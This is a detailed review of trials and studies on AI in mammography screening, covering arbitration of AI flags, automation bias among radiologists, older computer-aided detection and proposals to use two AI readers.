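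In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing an AI score. If they found many more cancers than the AI group's single readers did among mammograms the AI would score low, the scores or the loss of the second reader would be doing harm. Lång and colleagues did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms during the trial, but they planned to store the trial's images for later analysis, so somebody could still make this comparison.

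PRAIM allows a rough version of this comparison, because its software scored the mammograms in both groups. Among those tagged "normal", radiologists found cancer about half as often in the AI group as in the control group, as one would expect if the tag made them less watchful. But this difference is based on 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other, and the radiologists partly chose which mammograms went into each, so it is only a reason to look further.

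PRAIM also preserved more independence than MASAI did. For 152,970 women in its AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI, and the other did not see its results. The safety-net alert came after the radiologist had given an opinion, whereas MASAI's radiologists saw the score first. But PRAIM's main comparison combined women with one AI-assisted reader and women with two.

MASAI tested several changes together. The AI decided how many radiologists read each mammogram, showed them a score, marked suspicious areas and singled out the top 1% for likely recall. The marks alone might have produced most of the extra detection, and the triage might only have reduced the workload. Removing the second reader may even have caused some cancers to be missed, while the marks helped radiologists find a larger number. Separating these effects would take a trial with more groups, such as a group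 in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's marks.

Many specialists would reply that a woman benefits when screening finds her cancer, whether or not her readers made independent errors. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, an expert panel acknowledges that the 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant but concludes that MASAI confirms a role for AI-supported reading. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, went further in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) and called the fall a clinically relevant improvement. Several Swedish regions have begun to use the method, according to Lund University.

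A service has a strong case for judging by outcomes when it plans to use an AI, readers and a screening interval similar to those already studied. Direct evidence from more than 100,000 women shows that the whole arrangement finds more cancers with fewer readings. A low phi would not make up for finding fewer cancers.

But the trial measured outcomes only for the arrangement it tested. A software update could lower the scores of a certain kind of tumour, and radiologists who have learned to trust low scores might then miss those tumours too. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead to over-reliance on AI, and they call for monitoring because the algorithms keep changing. If a service knows how often its radiologists find cancers that the AI has scored too low, it can estimate how well they would protect patients after such a change. Interval cancers would also reveal the problem,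 but only after a year or two.

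## Settling disagreements between a radiologist and an AI

When an AI replaces the second reader and flags a woman whom the first reader has cleared, arbitrators review her images and decide whether to recall her. If they dismiss the flag, her result is the same as the first reader's. The AI can therefore add to the cancers that the first reader finds only if arbitrators accept some of the flags that the first reader did not raise.

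English screening services send either disagreements only or every proposed recall to an arbitration panel. Under the second rule, the panel can decide not to recall a woman even if both readers recommended it.

Readers seem to flag more women for recall when they know that an arbitration panel will check every proposed recall. Warren and colleagues studied two London centres. At the one where the panel checked every proposed recall, at least one of the two human readers had flagged 11.2% of the women without cancer. At the other, where the panel checked only disagreements, the figure was 6.4%. After arbitration, each centre recalled about 3.5% of women without cancer.

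An AI second reader adds more arbitrations when only disagreements go to arbitration, because many false alarms on which two human readers would have agreed become disputes. If a panel already reviews every proposed recall, the AI adds only the cases that neither human reader would have flagged.

Partly for this reason, AI can lead to more recalls or fewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled six studies of various uses of AI. Recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one.

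### The London arbitration study

Warren and colleagues followed the records of 45,602 women for 39 months. The two centres had screened the women, mostly in 2016. For each woman, the study paired the first reader's opinion with the original second reader's and, separately, with that of Google's AI. Applying each centre's own rule to both pairs produced 8,732 cases for arbitration.

Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers then arbitrated these cases in pairs. They looked at the woman's current and earlier images first, then saw the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the AI's marks, so they knew when an opinion came from an AI. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but displayed no score. Only one of the 22 had used AI before, and they were trained with a ten-minute video, 100 example cases with the answers and a short pilot.

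| | Centre 1: disagreements only | Centre 2: every proposed recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations, human pair | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations, human-AI pair | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| Change in arbitrations | +142% | +22% |
| Change in reading time, as published | −36% | −44% |
| Change in reading time, counting all arbitrations | −33% | −34% |

The published time savings assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary read. They match the study's counts only if one divides the time saved by the time spent on ordinary reads, excluding the time already spent on arbitration when both readers are human. The last row includes that arbitration time, and the saving is then about a third at both centres. The AI also could not process the images of 8.7% of the women originally selected. Those women would still need two human readers, which lowers the overall saving to about 31%.

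The true saving could be larger if arbitrators dismiss most AI flags quickly. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which senior readers reviewed 1,345 cases that only an AI had flagged. About 90% of these reviews took no longer than an ordinary read, which averages about a minute. The London panels had two people, though, so even a quick review used twice as much staff time.

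After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% for the human-AI pair and 48.0% for the human pair, a difference of nine women among the 723 with cancer. Specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The human-AI pair was non-inferior on both measures, for which the study had set a margin of five percentage points. That margin is very loose for specificity, because a service could more than double its recalls and stay within it. The result did not depend on the loose margin, however, because the human-AI pair had the higher specificity.

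Most of the improvement in specificity came from centre 1, where the recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%, probably in large part because of the arbitration rule. Based on the published rates, the two human readers had agreed to recall roughly 750 women there, all of whom would have gone to the clinic without arbitration. The first reader and the AI agreed to recall only about 360, so the arbitration panel had a chance to dismiss many more of the false alarms.

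### Where the extra detections went

The AI had flagged many cancers that the original screen missed, but almost all of that advantage disappeared at arbitration. The table shows the share of each group that at least one reader flagged before arbitration and the share that the service would have recalled afterwards. "Next-round" cancers are those found at the following three-yearly screen.

| Cancers | Human pair, before | Human pair, after | Human-AI pair, before | Human-AI pair, after |
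|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the human-AI pair flagged about 124 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers, 73 more than the human pair. After arbitration, it was ahead by only ten. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with this AI did not lead to earlier detection.

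Of the 93 correct AI flags that the panels overruled, 13 were for cancers that the service had found at the original screen, 28 for interval cancers and 52 for next-round cancers. The panels overruled only about 4% of the AI's flags on cancers found at the original screen, which radiologists had by definition been able to see. They overruled 80 of about 105 flags (76%) for interval and next-round cancers, and 2,307 of 3,124 (74%) for women without cancer. So when the AI flagged a cancer that the original readers had not found, the panels were no more likely to recall the woman than if the flag had been a false alarm.

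The position of the AI's marks explains part of this. Specialists had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women:

- For 36 women, the AI had marked the wrong place.
- For 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- For 20, it had marked the cancer but also at least one harmless area.
- Four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one but not the other.

In the first group, a panel that looked where the AI had pointed would have correctly found nothing there. The AI's false marks may also have distracted the panel. The overruled cases had an average of 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

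Earlier mammograms seem to have mattered too. About three quarters of the 93 women had one available, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration. An area that has looked the same for three years is less worrying than a new one, and the arbitrators knew that the AI had not analysed the earlier images. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 21 arbitrators said the AI was unreliable in cases with earlier images. Fifteen of the 21 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

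### What the Stockholm panels did with AI flags

The London panels reviewed old cases, so their decisions didn't affect anyone's care. In the Stockholm study ScreenTrustCAD, the consensus discussion decided whether women were called back for tests. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, sorted 5,489 of these discussions by which readers, human or AI, had flagged the case.

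| Flagged by | Cases | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women it recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer.

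These figures don't show how many of the women whom the panel did not recall had cancer. Among the AI-only cases, 1,800 such women returned to routine screening without a biopsy, and the analysis counted a cancer only if a pathologist had confirmed it. Any real cancer that the panel dismissed was therefore counted as a correctly dismissed false alarm. The same applies to the 1,595 dismissed flags from a single radiologist. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers plan to check for interval cancers once enough time has passed.

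The London study did have that follow-up. Of the 2,400 women whose AI flags the panels overruled, 93 (3.9%) were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, compared with about 0.6% of women whom neither the first reader nor the AI had flagged. An overruled AI flag was therefore a sign of higher risk, though about 25 of every 26 such women were not diagnosed with cancer.

### Do panels undervalue the AI?

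Dembrower and colleagues suggest that radiologists rely less on an AI's flag than on a colleague's, which could make AI look less useful than it is. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) describe the 93 London decisions as mistakes and call for work on trust and on explaining the AI's results. Xi and Golden both work for Google, which made the system.

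The Stockholm researchers also offer a more innocent explanation, which is that the panel may have recalled few of the AI's cases because the signs on those mammograms were harder for a radiologist to see. The 22% figure is not enough to test this, because it is an average for only the women the panel recalled. Suppose 86 of the AI's flags were for something visible and the other 1,800 were for tissue that looked normal. A sensible panel would recall the 86 and find cancer in many of them, but recalling another hundred women might find none. Whether the panel was too strict depends on the chance of cancer in the next woman it would have recalled.

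Other services give a rough idea of what happens when panels are less strict. The table adds Stockholm and GEMINI to the earlier comparison of the German and Hungarian services studied by Lehnen et al. and Ng et al.

| | AI-only flags | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Flags reviewed per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 861 | 17.3% | 6.7% | 86 |
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 99 |
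| GEMINI | 1,345 | 4.1% | 20% | 122 |
| Hungary | 2,210 | 3.2% | 34% | 92 |

The German meetings recalled about four times the share of AI-flagged cases that the Stockholm panel did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. The comparison is rough because the services used different AI products and thresholds, but it suggests that recalling more of these cases would mostly add false alarms.

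Not all panels hold the AI to a higher standard. In GEMINI, 20% of the women recalled because of the AI had cancer, close to the centre's usual 21.9%. In Germany, 6.7% of the women recalled because of the AI had cancer, compared with 15.2% of those recalled after ordinary double reading.

Sossavi and colleagues tested more directly whether radiologists distrust a mark because an AI made it. Their second readers saw the first reader's marks as identical boxes and made the final decision. In a random half of the cases, they also learned whether the first reader was a person or an AI. They dismissed no correct marks from people but 13 from the AI, seven when they knew the source and six when they didn't. If prejudice were the main cause, hiding the source should have prevented most of these errors. The cause was probably something about the marks themselves, such as the subtlety of the tumours,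 whose median size was 11 mm, or the position of the boxes.

The readers caught more mistakes when they knew whether the first reader was a person or the AI, correcting 19.1% of the first reader's errors compared with 13.6% when they did not know. Their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high after an AI error as after a human one, mainly because they rejected the AI's false alarms. Some scepticism was useful here because this AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers. The images came from a set in which cancer was far more common than in screening, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

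Many interval cancers are also invisible to arbitrators. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer. Even in hindsight, they could see no abnormality in the mammograms of 82 women (69%). An AI may respond to a pattern in such an image that predicts cancer, but a panel that sees only normal tissue in the area the AI marked has little reason to send the woman for a biopsy.

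The evidence therefore suggests that panels mostly dismiss marks they cannot verify. If the London panels had accepted every AI flag they overruled, the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%, with at most one cancer for every 26 extra recalls, or about one for every 45 if only correctly placed marks count. Real underuse of the AI is most plausible for the 24 women for whom it had marked the cancer and nothing else, and for the 13 whose cancers radiologists had found at the original screen. But the panels missed about as many cancers like those 13 when the second reader was human.

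The Stockholm panel may have made a different mistake by giving too little weight to the absence of an AI flag. It recalled 623 women whom one or both radiologists had flagged but the AI had not. These women accounted for 46% of all recalls but only 18 of the 235 cancers in the analysis. Recalling fewer of them could have spared many women a needless clinic visit, but it would have risked missing some of the 18 cancers.

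### Simulations that assume the panel's decision

Old screening records contain no arbitration decision on cases that only the AI flagged. Researchers who use these records have to assume what the decision would have been, and that assumption can determine the result.

To settle disagreements between the first reader and the AI, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, used the original arbitration decision where there was one. Otherwise they used the second human reader's opinion, which always matched the first reader's. If only the AI flagged a woman, the simulation cleared her, as if an arbitration panel had rejected every such flag. The AI therefore could not add any cancers in the simulation to those that double reading had found.

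In estimating 231 extra cancers, Kelly and colleagues effectively made the opposite assumption, that the panel accepts every correct flag. The London panels fell between the two assumptions but closer to the first, because about a quarter of the AI's flags on interval and next-round cancers led to a recall.

Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell tested a range of assumptions about how arbitration would have settled disagreements between radiologists and an AI. They used 108,970 screens from BreastScreen WA, the public programme in Western Australia. In 20,120 of these, the radiologists and the AI disagreed and no arbitration had taken place. They assigned recall decisions to those screens at random, with different probabilities for women with screen-detected cancers, interval cancers and no cancer, and repeated this 1,000 times.

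Even a perfect panel would have raised detection only from 6.97 to 7.30 cancers per 1,000 screens. If the panel recalled every disputed screen-detected cancer, it also had to recall at least 63% of the disputed interval cancers to be reasonably sure of any improvement. If it recalled only 80% of the disputed screen-detected cancers, it had to recall 91% of the interval cancers. The London panels recalled about 9 of the 37 women with interval cancers whom the AI had flagged, or 24%. The two programmes differ, but this low rate suggests that similar panels would be unlikely to improve detection in Western Australia. The Western Australian recall rate would also have exceeded its usual 3.38% if the panel had recalled more than 6.5% of the women without cancer whose cases were disputed.

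Using the AI's score in place of a consensus panel can lead to unnecessary recalls. In *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis*, 424 cases in one simulated workflow had no real consensus decision, so the researchers assumed a recall for those with the highest AI scores. This added 120 recalls but no additional cancer detections. A real panel might have dismissed most of those recalls.

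A projection can come close to the live result when the AI joins two readers instead of replacing one. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* estimated from old British mammograms that extra reviews of the cases AI flagged would find 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women. The live GEMINI reviews found about 1.0 more per 1,000.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold, which gives arbitrators fewer false alarms. In GEMINI, a stricter setting would have cut the extra reviews from 1,345 to 896 and the recalls from 55 to 45, while still flagging 10 of the 11 extra cancers. This agrees with the Hungarian simulation described earlier. Panels might also do better with a shorter list, since cancer would be more common among the cases they saw.

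The AI could also analyse earlier mammograms. The GEMINI reviewers dismissed more than half of the extra cases after looking at earlier images, so an AI that made the same comparison might not have flagged many of them. This is a reasonable guess, but such a system has yet to be tested with real arbitrators.

Warren and colleagues suggest showing the panel more information, including the AI's confidence in each box and the type of abnormality it has detected. They also recommend better training, as do Sossavi and colleagues. The London arbitrators wanted to learn afterwards which of the AI's flags had been cancers. No trial has tested these ideas yet. They could help with the 24 women whose cancers the AI marked accurately, but a more persuasive display would do harm where the box is in the wrong place. There is better evidence for telling arbitrators that a mark comes from an AI. Sossavi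 and colleagues randomly varied whether readers were told this, and telling them helped them correct errors without clearly increasing the number of correct marks they dismissed.

A service could recall women with the highest AI scores without arbitration. The MASAI interim analysis suggests this might be efficient, because 28% of the women with the very highest scores had cancer, compared with about 20% of the women recalled in the London study. But skipping arbitration would remove the human check on the AI's false alarms. It also might not catch the extra cancers that the London panels dismissed, because those may not have had the highest scores.

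Another option is to alert the individual radiologist before the consensus meeting, as PRAIM's safety net does. In Eisemann and colleagues' study, radiologists changed their opinion after 48% of the alerts, far more often than the Stockholm panel recalled a woman whom only the AI had flagged. The two figures are hard to compare because the safety net covered a much smaller share of mammograms than the roughly 5.5% that the Stockholm AI flagged, and a changed opinion did not always lead to a recall.

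For flags that a panel cannot verify on the mammogram, Warren and colleagues also mention offering some women additional imaging or an earlier next screen. This fits the London results better than asking arbitrators to trust the AI more. Women whose AI flags the panels dismissed were about six times as likely to be diagnosed with cancer as women whom nobody had flagged, and an ultrasound or MRI might show what the mammogram did not. But about one woman in 19 would have qualified, and nearly all of them were healthy. No study has yet measured how many of their cancers the extra scans would find, or how many false alarms they would cause.

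## Automation bias when the reviewer sees the AI's answer

Arbitration panels often overrule an AI, but a radiologist who sees the AI's answer while still judging the mammogram may make the opposite mistake and defer to it. She may recall a healthy woman she would otherwise have cleared, because the AI flagged something harmless. She may also miss a cancer she would otherwise have found, because when the AI marks nothing she searches less carefully or dismisses something she did notice. Psychologists call this second mistake an error of omission.

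Suppose an AI finds 80 of 100 cancers, and the service recalls a woman if either the AI or the radiologist flags her. Without seeing the AI's results, the radiologist finds 15 of the 20 cancers the AI missed, so the pair finds 95. If seeing the AI's negative results makes her find only 10 of those 20, the pair finds 90, even though her skill hasn't changed.

Wrong flags from the AI also weaken the pair, by leading the radiologist to flag healthy women she would otherwise have cleared. Suppose a service recalls only women whom both the AI and the radiologist flag, and the AI flags 500 healthy women. If the radiologist would have flagged 100 of them unaided but flags 250 after seeing the AI's marks, the service has two and a half times as many false alarms.

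### Experiments with older marking software

Researchers first studied these errors in mammography with older marking software, known as computer-aided detection (CAD). In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without R2 ImageChecker. The software did not significantly change their average sensitivity or specificity.

Two opposite effects can nearly cancel out in an average. Suppose the radiologist in the example makes every decision herself and the software only marks the images. The software would mark 80 of the cancers and miss the other 20. Without the marks, she misses 8 of the 80 and 5 of the 20, or 13 in all. With the marks, she misses 4 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, or 14 in all. Her total barely changes, but she misses twice as many of the cancers that the software also misses.

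The trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to test for this. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore put together a harder set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had failed to mark correctly. Twenty readers judged the set with the software's marks and 19 others without them.

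| Cancers | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Excluding those six, readers made the right decision on 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

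Alberdi and colleagues compared two groups of different readers, whom they had not assigned at random. The readers with the software recalled slightly fewer healthy women and did slightly worse even on cancers the software had marked correctly, so they may have been less inclined to recall women in general. That could explain part of the gap between the groups, but the gap was much wider for cancers the software had not marked.

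The readers who had the software also had reason to trust it. They had all taken part in the earlier trial, where the software missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them that the new set was different. It usually placed about two marks on each case, so a mammogram without marks was reassuring. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, but five of those thought the marks had been more useful than before.

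*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzes the original trial, grouping readers by skill and cancers by difficulty. The software raised the 44 less skilled readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six most skilled readers' sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points. The most skilled readers had the most to lose because they were the most likely to find cancers the software had missed. But the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers decided how to divide the groups after seeing the data.

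Other experiments favoured the software. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003) tested 19 radiologists on 31 mammograms from women who later had interval cancers and 89 normal ones. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without the software and 42.1% with it. They always read without it first, so the second look may have helped as well.

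### CAD in screening programmes

The British trial CADET II tested whether one reader with computer-aided detection (CAD) could replace two readers. It randomly assigned women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28, so the comparison was mostly paired. According to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, one reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06. One reader with CAD recalled 3.9% of women, and two readers recalled 3.4%.

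This was a good result for a service short of readers, although it led to about five extra recalls per 1,000 women. The readers may still have been affected by automation bias, because the totals could again be equal if they found more of the marked cancers but missed more of the unmarked ones.

The review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports conflicting later findings on cancer detection, and more recalls when a single reader used CAD.

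### What changed with deep learning

Current systems use deep learning, in which a neural network learns to recognize cancer from a very large number of images. They flag far fewer healthy women than the old software did. Reviewers now have more reason to pay attention to a flag and to trust a clear result.

Readers rarely see the AI miss a cancer, which makes its misses harder to guard against. In the study of five NHS services, Google's AI missed about 76 cancers that the services had found among 115,973 women. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about three such cancers and nearly 300 false alarms. She would therefore get far more practice at rejecting false alarms than at noticing cancers the AI had missed.

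In the best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the images look, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Sánchez includes the experiment among the main studies in his review, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also reports its results.

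| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | About 80% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These large falls overstate what would happen in a clinic. The researchers invented the AI's suggestions and made 12 out of 40 wrong. The ratings in the first column were made with correct advice, and may have been better than the radiologists would have managed alone. A wrong BI-RADS category doesn't always change the woman's care, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision. The experiment shows that even experts can follow bad advice, but it doesn't measure how many cancers they would miss as a result.

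In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used a real commercial AI and the whole double-reading process, including consensus discussions. Three radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, then read them again six weeks later with the AI's scores and marks. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

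With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found before and found 16 that they had previously missed. Some of these changes would have happened anyway. In the British CAD trial, readers changed about 28% of their decisions between two readings of the same case.

Seeing the AI's results led the radiologists to withdraw flags far more often than to add them. The first readers withdrew 66 of their 321 flags, including flags on 25 women with cancer. The second reader withdrew 102 of 251, including 32 on women with cancer. Together they added only six flags.

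Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. An AI can make readers stricter or more lenient overall, or it can lead them into extra mistakes by giving wrong advice. The first effect may be useful. The radiologists in their study had been recalling a third of the healthy women, probably because they sensed that the set contained many cancers, and the AI moved them back towards normal screening practice. But when both readers adjust their opinions to the same AI, those opinions are also likely to become more alike.

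### The Strasbourg study with AI as first reader

Radiologists can also be too sceptical, as the second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' Strasbourg study sometimes were. Four radiologists made the final decisions on 220 women, giving 1,760 double readings. Computer randomisation determined whether each first opinion came from the AI or from one of five other radiologists.

| | Human first reader | AI first reader |
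|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| First reader's specificity | 84.5% | 71.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Final specificity | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 85.0% | 80.8% |

As noted earlier, the second readers corrected the AI's errors more readily than their colleagues' (odds ratio 2.14). Knowing the source of the first opinion raised corrections from 13.6% to 19.1% of all readings, including those with no error to correct. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, because it raised more false alarms than the second readers could remove. They rejected 63% of its false marks on large calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless masses, which look more like cancer.

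Final sensitivity fell too, and the 13 correct AI marks that the second readers dismissed contributed more to this than the false alarms did. The AI was first reader in about half of the study's 368 readings of breasts with cancer, so those dismissals lowered sensitivity by about seven percentage points, more than the whole gap between the two arrangements. The false alarms don't directly explain the fall, since the AI had found almost as many cancers as the human first readers.

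### When people trust an AI too much or too little

A wrong flag seems more likely to mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists in Munich to look for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans, and to check a commercial AI's marks before the images. The three least experienced readers were confident that the places the AI had wrongly flagged were normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced were confident of this in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

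The inexperienced readers also benefited most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the study was so small that the fall could be due to chance. A hospital might accept that trade-off if missing an aneurysm is much worse than ordering another scan. Skill offers less protection when the AI wrongly gives a clear result, if Povyakalo and colleagues are right that the best readers' performance dropped the most on difficult cancers.

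Reviewers also appear to defer to the AI more when they are uncertain. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, the readers withdrew 30% and 48% of their flags on cases they had considered only mildly suspicious, but very few on cases that looked clearly malignant. They also deferred to it more often on distorted or uneven tissue than on calcium deposits. The AI therefore had the most influence on the cases where an independent second opinion is most valuable.

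People may also follow a flag they don't believe. Two of the Munich radiologists said they would feel obliged to order follow-up because of the possible legal consequences of ignoring the AI. Several readers assumed that the AI's makers had designed it to miss very little, and worried less about aneurysms it might have overlooked.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls the opposite tendency, rejecting information from an AI, "algorithmic aversion". The Strasbourg results suggest that frequent false alarms encourage it. A radiologist could easily have both problems with the same AI, dismissing its marks too readily because most are false and relying too much on its all-clear results because nearly all are right.

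### Simulating the effect on a pair

In 2024, researchers in the Australian state of Victoria estimated how much such influence would matter, using records of 149,105 screens and an AI they had built. In their simulation, people switched to the AI's answer in up to half of the cases where they disagreed with it. In three versions of the simulation, people switched only when the AI was right, only when it was wrong, or in either case.

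The effect of always deferring to the AI depended on how many radiologists were reading. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 75.0%, compared with 66.3% for the average radiologist, so a radiologist working alone would find more cancers by deferring to it. Two radiologists with arbitration had a sensitivity of 79.8%, which would fall to 75.0% if they always deferred to the AI.

Replacing one reader with the AI raised sensitivity to 82.3% if the AI's answer influenced nobody. Only the arbitrator saw that answer, and sensitivity stayed above that of ordinary double reading until the arbitrator deferred to the AI in about 30% of disagreements. Triage was affected more by the AI's influence, because every reader saw its answer. Triage sensitivity ranged from about 73%, if readers adopted half of the AI's mistakes, to about 83%, if they adopted half of its corrections. The extra cancers found in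 MASAI suggest that AI support helped readers overall in that trial.

The 30% safety margin may be too generous. The simulated arbitrator recalled 97.5% of women with cancer, but the researchers took that figure from cases that human readers had disputed and applied it to cancers that only the AI had flagged. The London panels recalled far fewer of those. Influence on this scale is also plausible, since one of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' readers withdrew 41% of all her flags after seeing the AI's results, although she was not arbitrating.

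### Safeguards against influence

The surest protection is to hide the AI's result until the reader has recorded an opinion and can no longer change it, as in ScreenTrustCAD, but the reader then gets no help from the AI's marks. The AI can still influence the arbitrators, but only in flagged cases.

A weaker version lets the reader record an opinion, then revise it after seeing the AI's result. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, tested this with ten trainee radiologists in Romania. The trainees saw the AI's output alongside their own earlier ratings and changed only 9.7% of the 2,230. They identified 72.0% of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious before the changes and 82.3% after. But the study used the experts' opinion as the standard rather than confirmed cancer, and it had no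 comparison group that took a second look without the AI.

In a laboratory experiment on searching for rare targets, participants missed fewer targets overall when they searched first and then saw the computer's marks than when the marks were visible from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. When participants could choose whether to see the marks, they used them in only 34% of trials.

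Telling people to look first may not be enough. Alberdi and colleagues' readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's marks, but they still did badly on cancers the software hadn't marked. They recorded their decisions only after seeing the marks, so there was no record of their first impressions.

A service could go further and keep every flag from the reader's first opinion, so that the AI's result could add cases for arbitration but not remove any. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, this would have kept the flags that readers withdrew on women with cancer, 25 in one reader role and 32 in the other. It would also have kept 111 withdrawn flags on healthy women. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, a far higher proportion of the kept flags would be false alarms.

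Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to disclose that an opinion comes from an AI. Disclosure helped in Strasbourg, but the readers there also knew how accurate the AI was and had seen a summary of its common mistakes, so disclosure might help less without that preparation. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

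Training has the weakest support so far. Inside Precision Medicine lists safeguards suggested after Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, including teaching users how an AI works and showing them its confidence. But Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with training in AI still followed a model's wrong advice. Practice on cancers that the particular AI has missed may be more useful than general lessons, since a radiologist would otherwise see only a few of them a year. The Strasbourg readers all received the same preparation, so that study cannot show whether such practice helps.

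## Using two AI systems as the two reviewers

A screening service could avoid many of the problems between radiologists and AI by using two AI products from different companies as the two readers. Each product would read every mammogram separately. A radiologist would see only the cases that at least one of them flagged, so most women would get their result without anyone looking at their images.

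In Stockholm, one AI flagged nearly as many cancers as two radiologists did, so using two AI systems is worth considering. Two products might do better than one if each catches cancers that the other misses.

None of the 13 studies in the 2026 review by Sossavi and colleagues pairs two AI products. The review leaves results for AI working alone out of its pooled estimates because no screening service works that way. EDITH will use several products, but only one at each centre. A randomised trial under way in Norway is testing AI for triage. It had enrolled about 30,000 of a planned 140,000 women when RSNA's *Leveraging AI Models to Ease Screening Mammogram Workloads* described it. None of these is a prospective trial of two AI reviewers, so the evidence on such pairs comes from running several products on old mammograms.

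### Choosing the thresholds and the rule

Different products score mammograms on different scales, so a fair comparison has each flag the same share of women. Martiniussen, Larsen and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare a commercial product, Lunit's Insight MMG, with an in-house model from the Norwegian Computing Center on 129,434 examinations from Norway's screening programme. The specificities below are estimates from their counts.

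| | Flagging 3.2% of examinations | Flagging 11.1% of examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers found, commercial product | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| Screen-detected cancers found, in-house model | 81.8% | 93.7% |
| Specificity, either one | About 97% | About 89% |

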